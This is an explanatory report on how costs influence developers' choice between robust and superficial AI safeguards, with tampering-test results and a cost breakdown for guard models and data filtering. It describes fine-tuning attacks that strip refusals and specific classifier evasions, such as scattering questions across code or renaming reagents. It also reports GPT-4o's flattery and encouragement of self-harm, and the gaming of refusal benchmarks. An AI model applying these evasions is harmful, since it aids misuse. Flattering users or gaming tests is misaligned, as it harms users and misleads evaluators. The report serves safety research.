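# How the cost of safety techniques shapes which AI developers adopt robust or superficial safeguards

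## Safety techniques, their costs and the developers who choose them

A technical safeguard is a method for keeping an AI model from helping with harmful tasks such as fraud, computer intrusion or making a biological weapon. Safeguards differ in cost and in how well they withstand attacks. Some act on the model's training data, some on the model itself, and some on the software around it. Cost may determine which safeguards a developer adopts, and developers with little money may end up with the weak ones.

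### How developers make and release a language model

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large number of examples. Training adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that store what it has learned. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text. In pre-training, the model learns to predict that text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so. People write sample answers and rate the model's own, and further training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. Finally, developers build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and often some filters.

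Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but modifying a finished one costs far less, so there are two kinds of developer. A base developer trains a general model from scratch. An adapter modifies someone else's model for a particular use, such as legal drafting or a minority language, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples).

Base developers release their models in two main ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and users send it requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the more familiar term "open source" because many such releases leave out the training data or the full code. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of the two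 groups. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the leading open-weight models level with closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Nobody can recall released weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. A hosting site can take down its own copy, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who has saved the file can keep running and sharing it. The developer also cannot monitor how people use their copies or make them install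 a corrected version.

### Where four common safeguards act

Data filtering is the earliest safeguard. The developer removes hazardous material, such as certain virology papers, from the training data so that the model never learns it. Only a base developer can do this for the bulk of a model's knowledge, because developers who adapt an existing model start after pre-training is over. If an attacker removes the filtered model's refusals, it still knows little about the hazardous subject, so the attacker has to teach it. However, the attacker can also supply the missing information in the prompt. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them when the prompt contained the relevant text.

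Refusal training is part of post-training. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it declines such requests by itself. Anyone who can train the weights can apply or reverse refusal training, including developers who adapt existing models. Researchers use the term "tampering" for changing a model's parameters to undo its safeguards. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten harmful question-and-answer pairs were enough to reverse refusal training. Developers who adapt models sometimes weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune for an innocent purpose.

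Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safe behaviour survive later fine-tuning. It changes the model's weights, and the developer has to apply it before release. PATCHER, the method in the 2026 paper, is one example. The developer first simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful examples for many steps and recording how much each weight changed. The developer then adds those changes to the original model's weights and trains it to answer safely despite them. Simulating a new attack for every small update would take too much computation, so PATCHER reuses each recorded attack for many updates. Base developers are the obvious users, though an adapter who publishes weights could in principle use the method too.

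A guard model, the last safeguard to act, is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs while people are using the system. Whoever operates the service can install one, even if they haven't trained any model themselves, but people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can leave it off. Developers still publish guard models alongside open weights, and businesses can use them to protect their customers.

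### Robust and superficial safeguards

A robust safeguard still works after determined attempts to evade or remove it, while a superficial one works in ordinary use but is easy to evade or remove. People usually evade a safeguard by finding wording that gets a harmful answer out of an unaltered model. They remove one by tampering with the model or switching off a filter.

Whether a safeguard is robust or superficial depends partly on how the model is released. A good guard model may hold up well when it runs on the developer's servers, where attackers cannot remove it. The same guard model is superficial when it is distributed with downloadable weights, because attackers can run the weights without it. Refusal training has a similar problem. One explanation is the shallow alignment hypothesis, which holds that some kinds of post-training change a model's visible refusals more readily than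 the knowledge behind them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds evidence compatible with this hypothesis in selected models, but not enough to conclude that post-training changes only style.

Robustness also comes in degrees. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the attack burdensome. How burdensome it needs to be depends on the attacker. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish accidental misuse from motivated attacks in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. A defence that is adequate against careless fine-tuning may be nearly useless against a skilled adversary.

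### Four kinds of cost

Some safeguards, such as data filtering and tamper-resistant training, have mainly a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. Others have a running cost that grows with each use. A guard model, for example, needs computing power for every request it screens.

The cost of building a safeguard is higher per user for developers with fewer users. A safeguard that cost a million dollars to build would come to one cent per user for a developer with a hundred million users, but a hundred dollars per user for a developer with ten thousand. Running costs don't put small developers at the same disadvantage, because a service with few users has few requests to screen. The developer of an open-weight model pays to train a guard model, but whoever runs the open-weight model pays to operate the guard model and may choose not to use it.

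The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the loss of general usefulness that a safety technique causes. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous chemistry may also refuse homework, or get worse at arithmetic. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" brings, and cites an experiment on a reasoning model in which better safety accompanied larger losses elsewhere. "Inevitably" seems too strong. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the tax as a set of trade-offs that appear under particular training methods and tests, which is a reason to measure it case by case. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the term more broadly, to the computing power and time that safety work takes away from a race to build stronger models. It is clearer to count those as fixed or running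 costs and to keep "safety tax" for lost usefulness.

Compliance costs are what a developer spends to meet a legal requirement and to show that it has done so. Özcan and colleagues describe how the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, encourages open-weight developers to document their models clearly and to tell downstream users about the risks. This paperwork takes staff time even when the model itself does not change.

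### Resources and openness

Whether a developer is small and whether it releases its model weights are separate questions, though discussions of this subject often assume that open-weight developers are small. "Small" here means having limited money, computing power and specialist staff.

Many open developers are large. Casper and colleagues' list of the organisations behind the ten most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 includes Alibaba, Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It also includes OpenAI, whose main business is closed models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* accompanied OpenAI's open release of August 2025. A university group, GSAI-ML, is also on the list, so small open developers can reach a wide public too. Other developers adapt existing models and publish the modified versions on Hugging Face, a hosting site with more than 200,000 text-generation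 models by mid-2025.

Small closed developers attract less attention. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use website chatbots to serve customers. Such a firm may train the model further on its own data and never publish any weights. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, is a large closed developer.

Releasing a model's weights may leave its developer with less money. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), an opinion piece, relays reports that some open-weight labs struggle to raise capital because investors see less profit in a model whose weights are free. If those reports are right, a simple comparison of open and closed developers would mix up the effect of releasing weights with the effect of having less money. Comparing large open developers with small open ones, and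 with large closed ones, is more informative.

### The cost hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that cost pushes small and open-weight developers towards cheap patches, such as a round of refusal training or a guard model that users can leave off. The argument for small developers is that they must spread fixed costs over few users. Open-weight developers cannot put a guard model between the user and the weights, as closed developers can, so they must build any lasting protection into the model before release. They also earn nothing directly from each later use to pay for that work.

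There is some support for the idea that cost affects which safety techniques developers adopt. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques that are simple to implement and do little damage to general abilities. That is plausible, but it comes from researchers presenting their own technique, and they did not measure adoption. Cost may also deter well-funded developers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) expects private frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, to avoid techniques with a high safety tax for fear of falling behind. The hypothesis therefore requires cost to influence small and open-weight developers more than others.

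Three other explanations predict much the same behaviour.

**Developers may bear little of the harm.** In Tsoy's mathematical model, a provider rents out a language model to competing firms, and only the firms bear the losses when it fails. The firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model, but the provider collects only part of the gain from safety, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic replies and bad advice, not catastrophes. A developer that gives its weights away has no fee to raise, so its incentive should be weaker still, although that inference goes beyond Tsoy's model. Bengio and colleagues add that it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm from a modified open-weight model. On this account, making developers liable would help more than making safeguards cheaper.

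**No robust technique may exist for open release.** Rosati and colleagues write that no known method definitively prevents people from retraining open weights for harmful ends. Their own defence rescales some of the weights so that further training becomes very slow while the model's answers stay the same. Applying it to a model with 20 billion parameters takes under 15 seconds. Yet they also prove that an attacker who knows enough about the method can undo it, using computation that grows only in proportion to the model's size. The defence's weakness is therefore not a matter of expense. Data filtering is harder to reconcile with the claim that no robust technique exists, because Bengio and colleagues report that it can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add after training. The claim is therefore stronger for refusals than for hazardous knowledge,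 which a developer can sometimes keep out of the model altogether.

**Developers may not share the concern.** Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded open-weight text models and found that their makers had quite different aims. One seemed to want a small model that performs well for its price, another was working towards human-level AI, and a third had made openness its mission. A developer committed to openness can be sincere about safety and still doubt that locking models up promotes it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine safety, while conceding that fine-tuning removes a model's guardrails with very little computing power. Other developers may simply be indifferent to safety, which would show most clearly where they skip even the cheap patches. A possible example is GLM-5.2, a strong model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According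 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, though a company able to train such a model could surely afford some refusal training.

Developers' publications about their safeguards do not show which of these explanations is correct. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of prominent open-weight models and found no mention of tamper-resistant training, even in reports from large companies. They suggest that developers may not be using such techniques, may be using them without saying so, or may lack methods that work. The lack of any mention in large companies' reports counts against a simple version of the cost hypothesis, in which developers that can afford robust safeguards adopt them and disclose that they have.

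## Testing whether a safeguard is robust or superficial

Evaluators must be able to recognise a superficial safeguard before they can find out whether cost pushes developers towards using them. Developers' own descriptions are a poor guide, and so is the simplest safety test, which counts how often a model refuses harmful requests.

### What a refusal score misses

A refusal benchmark measures how many requests a model refuses from a fixed list of harmful ones. It detects models with no working safeguards, but a superficial safeguard can score as well as a robust one because both work in ordinary use.

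Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that a base model with no safety training can score well on a safety test if its answers begin with a few words of refusal. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two such models. One gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and the other to 85.4%. When the researchers supplied the opening words "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue, these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. A safety-trained version of the second model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of the instructions without the supplied words.

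A developer could therefore earn a near-perfect score by teaching a model little more than how to begin a refusal. Qi and colleagues found signs that real safety training does much the same. They measured how far the predictions of safety-trained models differed from those of their base versions at each token (a word or part of a word) of a harmful answer. The differences were large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They called this pattern shallow safety alignment. Their claim is narrower than the shallow alignment hypothesis described earlier, which concerns what a model still knows, and it is easier to test.

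The problem gets worse when developers aim for the score. *EvalSafetyGap* applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Casper and colleagues worry that, without common tests of tampering, developers have a reason to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. If buyers and regulators look only at refusal rates, the cheapest way to satisfy them is a safeguard that only raises refusal rates.

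### Why refusal training is often shallow

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain why safety training mainly changes the opening words of a model's answers. Training changes a model mainly where its predictions are poor, and once an answer has begun with an apology, even a base model can predict most of the rest of the refusal.

They also prove this for an idealised case. Suppose that, after some point in the answer, the base model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, for some small ε. The gradient of the model's predictions, which measures how much they respond to a small change in the weights, is then less than C√(2ε) at the start of safety training. C is a constant that limits how strongly the network's raw outputs depend on its weights. As ε approaches zero, the later tokens contribute almost nothing to training.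 Real models fit this assumption only loosely. In the two that the researchers measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had already given a similar explanation, in which the training signal weakens as the answer goes on.

Other researchers have looked inside the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one study that traced the safety behaviour of Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. Another found that as few as 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites theoretical work by Ji and colleagues in which later fine-tuning pulls a safety-trained model back towards what it learned in pre-training. Reasoning models, which write out their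 working before they answer, can also have superficial safeguards. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes a study of poorly aligned reasoning models that recognised harmful prompts and leaned towards refusal through most of their working. That tendency dropped sharply just before the answer.

Safety training does not have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of safety training and found that average suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signals of harm persist deep into a harmful answer, and used those signals to restore refusals. So the model may still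 detect the harm, but ordinary training has not connected that detection to refusing.

Lyu and colleagues doubt that shallowness is the whole problem. A model can start giving a harmful answer after a long stretch of refusal, so they want training to teach models to recover at any point. Still, shallowness seems to be a common result of current methods, and one that developers can reduce. The remedies change only post-training, so a developer that already does refusal training could probably afford them. However, they mostly make models harder to trick, and those models may still be easy to retrain.

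### Expert attempts at evasion

A better test than a fixed list is to have skilled people try to get harmful answers out of the unaltered model, changing their approach as they learn how the safeguard behaves. The result means little unless the testers report the conditions, including how long they tried. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that success rates also depend on how many attempts the testers make, who judges the answers and what access the testers have. It found no single protocol that evaluators apply consistently to leading models.

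Replaying known attacks from a list is an especially misleading test. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, review cases in which a defence looked strong against fixed attacks and then failed against people who adapted to it. They recommend a check from older security research, which is to plot the success rate against the number of attempts and confirm that doubling the attempts doesn't raise it. This matters because most real attackers who can make a hundred attempts can also make a thousand.

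For a hosted service, a demanding test of this kind is a fairly good measure of how well the safeguard works in practice. The operator of a guard model, such as Anthropic with its Constitutional Classifiers, can repair it when testers find a gap. The same test provides almost no evidence about the safety of a downloadable copy, because whoever holds the copy can switch the guard model off. An evaluator who calls a guard model "robust" therefore needs to specify whether that applies to the hosted or the downloadable release.

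Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through the service. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that these customers can also remove refusals. The host can control the customer's training run or repair the model afterwards, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) observes that both remedies require central control. Open-weight developers lack that control, so evaluators need to test their safeguards by tampering with the weights.

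### Tests after tampering

In a tampering test, the evaluator modifies a copy of the model as an attacker might, then measures how useful its answers to harmful requests have become and how much general ability it has kept. General ability matters because a damaged model may comply with a harmful request but may not give help that works. When Hossain and colleagues pushed one model towards harmful answers without trying to preserve its other abilities, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

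They therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on that test by at most a tenth of its original value. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and searched for the most effective settings of each. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (fully useful for the harmful purpose). Every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack on it, including five that other researchers had given special defences. Most of the tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early trials at 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

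Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps training the model. They applied six defences to four models, trained each defended model on harmful examples at three speeds, and measured its harmfulness at 21 points during training. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale. For one of the models, at the highest speed, the defended versions finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended version finished at 0.528.

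Some defences held up better than others. One kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on one model, but that model started with much lower general ability than its undefended counterpart (42.5% accuracy against 66.4%). On another model, the same defence let harmfulness rise, but general ability fell steeply, leaving the attacker with a much less useful model. The researchers also note that their longest attack was limited, so even the defence that held might fail if the attack continued.

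Their explanation is that the developer has to choose a defence before the attacker chooses an attack. They examined fifteen defences and found that each one protects against only a limited range of attacks, such as a short simulated attack or a small change to the weights. After release, the attacker decides how long to train and can go beyond that range. PATCHER, the method described earlier, simulates longer attacks, which should extend the range it protects against, but an attacker could in principle still train past it.

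A single measurement at the end of a test can miss how long a safeguard held up. *TamperTest*, a testing framework presented at a 2026 workshop, measures the model throughout the tampering and combines the results into one comparable score. A safeguard that delays harm for a long time therefore scores better than one that fails immediately, even if their final measurements are the same.

### Authors' claims and outside tests

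People who invent a defence usually report better results than people who test it later. Casper and colleagues reviewed the field and concluded that, in outside tests, the best tamper-resistant training withstands only several hundred steps (weight updates) of harmful fine-tuning. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples.

Those figures use different units, which may explain some of the apparent disagreement. A step usually processes several examples at once, so 10,000 examples amount to 1,250 steps at eight examples per step, and to about 156 steps at 64. The difference in units cannot explain the case of TAR, a prominent method, because the paper that introduced it, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), counted in steps. The paper called TAR the first method to prove robust under the rigorous testing it considered, and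 claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

Qi and colleagues retested TAR and an older method called RepNoise, using only the kinds of attack that the inventors had said their methods could resist. For RepNoise, they used the inventors' own model, code and data, but shuffled the training examples. When they repeated the attack with different random orders, the defence failed in some runs. TAR failed under similarly small variations.

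Rosati and colleagues later compared ten earlier methods by counting the steps a model needed to reach 60% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The model protected with TAR reached 60% after 66 to 126 steps at four of their five training speeds, and stayed below it for the full 510 steps at the slowest. At those four speeds, it needed roughly three to seven times as many steps as an ordinary Llama model, though the ordinary model started closer to 60%. Even data filtering looked weaker here than in its inventors' tests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported resistance to more fine-tuning than any earlier work had tried, but in this comparison its filtered model reached 60% after about 126 steps at the fastest speed.

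TAR also had a high safety tax. Hossain and colleagues found that it lowered the model's worst-case harmfulness by 0.12 but cut its score on the general knowledge test from about 45% to 18%. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A developer may have rejected TAR to avoid a loss of quality that more spending would not have fixed.

### Theoretical limits

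Better engineering may not close the gap, at least for the large family of defences that work by making harmful training slow. Rosati and colleagues proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this slowdown, and found that the work required grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength. If the developer raises the strength from a thousand to a million, the attacker's work only about doubles. Rosati and colleagues conclude that lasting protection will need methods that do something other than slow training down.

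Filtering harmful documents out of the training data does not prove that a model will resist tampering, so a filtered model needs a tampering test like any other. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains why. If a developer removes every harmful document, the finished weights contain no information about those documents (the mutual information is zero). But that does not determine how quickly the model would learn the material later, because harmless texts may have taught it related skills. The paper's experiments also changed how fast a model learned without changing its outputs or removing any more data.

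Both results limit what a developer can guarantee, but neither shows that every released model is cheap to corrupt. The protection any safeguard can provide is also limited, because an attacker will not spend more on undoing it than it would cost to train or obtain an equivalent model without one.

### The cost of undoing a safeguard

Enough effort defeats any safeguard built into released weights, so it is useful to measure how much effort that takes. Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of burglar-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can decide whether that is long enough for the police to arrive. A model could have a similar rating that specifies the attacker's assumed skill, data and computing power, and the loss of ability that counts as failure.

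Training steps are a poor unit for rating a safeguard's robustness. The attacker's computing bill is roughly the number of tokens used in the harmful training times the computation per token and the price of computation. Computation per token depends heavily on the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which studies models of protein sequences, reports that a model with 3 billion parameters needs 4.1 times as much computation per token as one with 650 million. The attacker also has to find suitable data, pay for failed attempts and know what to do.

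Removing a safeguard by fine-tuning can cost very little. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Longer runs on larger models might cost hundreds, which would not deter anyone seriously trying to build a weapon. Only one person has to pay, because the altered model can be shared like any other file, and people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. On this view, it makes little practical difference whether a safeguard withstands fifty steps or five thousand, and a developer that skips expensive tamper-resistant training loses little.

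One reply is that computing power is the easiest thing for an attacker to get. Training a model to answer questions it used to refuse takes few examples, but restoring knowledge that was filtered out of its training data requires specialist material, which may be scarce or hard for a non-expert to judge. This is plausible for some subjects, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the data is, and nobody should rely on it without testing it.

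Modest resistance is also useful when people make little effort to remove a safeguard, or weaken it by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that one defence lowered average harmfulness after innocent fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did nothing against deliberate attacks. Against a deliberately weakened attack, another defence with carefully chosen settings cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a second. A business that adapts open models for its customers might reasonably pay for that protection, though it does not address the worry about weapons.

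Safeguards may take more computation to undo as models grow. *DETER* (2026) tests a method that suppresses hazardous knowledge during pre-training. Undoing it took more than five times as much computation in the largest model as in the smallest. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, showed no such increase. In the largest model, the pre-training method took nearly fourteen times as much fine-tuning to undo as unlearning did. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found a similar gap, about thirteenfold, between the strictest form of data filtering and unlearning in a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

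The evidence on filtering alone is less encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, larger filtered models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training. The protein study found the opposite on one measure, but in another test, fine-tuning to restore performance on viral proteins took a similar amount of computing at every model size. The study's largest model had 3 billion parameters, about a fortieth of the size of gpt-oss-120b, so any forecast for leading models would extrapolate a long way.

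If resistance does grow with scale, the benefit will go to base developers, because adapters arrive too late to change pre-training, whatever their budget.

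## Working out what each safeguard costs

A developer adding a safeguard has to pay for computing, data, staff and testing, and may have to postpone a release. Users may also find that the protected model refuses harmless requests or answers less well when it doesn't refuse (the safety tax). A technique that does well in one of these respects can do badly in another.

### The price of an hour's computing

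Researchers usually report computing in chip-hours, most commonly hours on an H100, a specialised processor made by NVIDIA. Rental prices vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the hourly rate on a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. For chips rented without a contract, Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour as of November 2026 and cites a median near $3.39. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists reserved blocks of time on Amazon's cloud at $5.97 an hour.

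The conversions below use $3.39. A developer with a long contract might pay about a third less, and an Amazon customer might pay about three-quarters more.

### Guard models

Anthropic has published detailed running costs for its guard models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. The company wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had Claude use it to generate many example prompts and answers. It then trained two classifiers on those examples, one to screen prompts and one to screen answers. This avoided most of the human labelling, though a contractor supplied a set of harmless queries. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attacks, the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

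They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could be close to zero. The extra computing was a more obvious problem for a company with a large service.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could get past the first version by scattering a harmful question across a piece of computer code, or by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Each classifier read only the prompt or only the answer, so it missed the connection between them. The researchers replaced both classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the guard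 model needed 50% more computation.

A two-stage design brought the cost down. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which costs three times as much per exchange. The small classifier never refuses anything itself, so it can be over-cautious without annoying users. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs 1/3 and runs on every exchange. The larger one runs on about 10% of exchanges, which adds an average of 1/10. The average cost is therefore about 0.43 units per exchange, 77% of which comes from the small classifier. Together with a newer, more efficient second-stage model, this design cost less than a fifth as much as the single classifier.

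The first screen accounted for 77% of the spending, so even making the second screen free would have saved less than a quarter of the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the first screen with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already produces as it generates text. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

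In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two decide together. This system uses 3.5% as much computing as the first version. If the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the final system should add about 0.8%, which is consistent with the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries.

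Refusals probably fell by less than the difference between 0.38% and 0.05%, because Cunningham and colleagues put the old system's refusal rate at 0.073% of traffic when they compared all their systems. The two-stage design without a probe refused 0.036%, slightly less than the final system. A guard model leaves the main model's weights unchanged, so it reduces usefulness only through wrong refusals, which were rare by 2026.

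Building and testing the guard model was more expensive than these running costs suggest. The 2026 paper has 29 authors, all from Anthropic. Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At an assumed $100 an hour, that testing would cost about $174,000. Testers had already spent more than 3,000 hours over two months on a prototype, which refused too many harmless queries and used too much computing to be practical. In the public trial of its replacement in February 2025, people spent another 3,700 hours on attacks, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes to the four who got through all eight levels. A developer that copies the design could skip some of this testing, since much of it was part of inventing the method, but would still have to test its own version.

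The cheapest version uses a probe that reads the main model's internal activity, so a company can build one if it hosts an open-weight model but not if it rents a closed model through a service. A company that rents could instead put a separate classifier, perhaps a free one, around the service.

### Data filtering

*Deep Ignorance*, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gives an unusually full account of the cost of filtering training data. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents about dangerous biology.

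The filter works in two steps. A program first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of them and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as hazardous. In a stricter version, the researchers dropped every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the total, without running the classifier. This saves computing but discards harmless text. On a varied set of test documents, the keyword search caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

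*Deep Ignorance* reports that its filter used 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed for training. About 70% of the filter's operations went into preparing it, mostly to generate synthetic data with a language model and partly to label existing documents with one. A developer does this preparation once per subject. The remaining operations depend on the amount of text, not the size of the model being trained, so the filter's share should shrink as models grow. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, it would be about 0.08%.

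Filtering accounts for a larger share of the rental bill than of the arithmetic. The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $9,800 at $3.39 an hour (about $5,800 at $2 and $17,200 at Amazon's rate). Training one model took about 15,632 chip-hours, or $53,000 at the same $3.39 rate, so the filter cost 18% as much as the training. The chips must have done far less arithmetic per hour while filtering, because at their training speed they would have finished the filter's operations in about 130 chip-hours. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors and may have left the H100s waiting. A developer that ran the search on cheaper machines could probably filter the data for well under $9,800.

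Data and testing cost more than the filter itself. To build the filter, the researchers needed examples of hazardous documents, so they used 24,453 papers from an existing collection called WMDP. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and test questions, which also cover subjects besides biology. They could use the collection for free, but a developer worried about a subject that nobody has labelled would have to pay experts to label documents. To check whether filtering had damaged the model, they also had to train an unfiltered one for comparison, which would cost another $53,000. Their computing contract for all the training runs came to $476,000, about nine times the price of a single run at $3.39 an hour.

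Labelling is sometimes cheaper. Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have already adopted filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* gives two examples. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Sequence databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, so these developers probably needed little expert labelling.

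Filtering adds little delay when it works the first time. It takes 1.5 days, compared with about five days of training on 128 chips. But a developer that discovers a filtering mistake after training has to train the model again.

The researchers found no loss of ability on subjects unrelated to the filtered material, but they had trained their models on too little text to compete with others of the same size, so they might have missed a small loss that would appear in a leading model. Filtering doesn't make a model refuse requests, but a biologist with a legitimate question may get a poor answer because the model wasn't trained on the relevant papers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites work showing that hazardous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards useful text. Filtering individual tokens preserves some of that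 text.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the researchers' post-training defences withstood. A later comparison by Rosati and colleagues was less favourable to the filtered models. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer chip, so an attacker could run it for one or two hundred dollars. The researchers expected collecting the training material to be the greater obstacle, and guessed that it could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

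The protection failed when the prompt contained the hazardous text, which the researchers tested with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that non-experts would struggle to answer without a particular scientific abstract. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, kept models from using the abstract, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for open-weight models, which anyone can connect to a search tool. They add that nobody has tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is worse at finding and using such material, as a human novice would be.

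The same weakness can be an advantage for a closed developer. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that such a developer could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

### Refusal training and its safety tax

Refusal training costs very little to run. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports training open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety examples. Ordinary training took 1 hour 49 minutes, which would cost about $49 even on a full server of eight H100s. The examples came from an existing public dataset, and a developer that wrote its own would pay far more for people's time than for computing.

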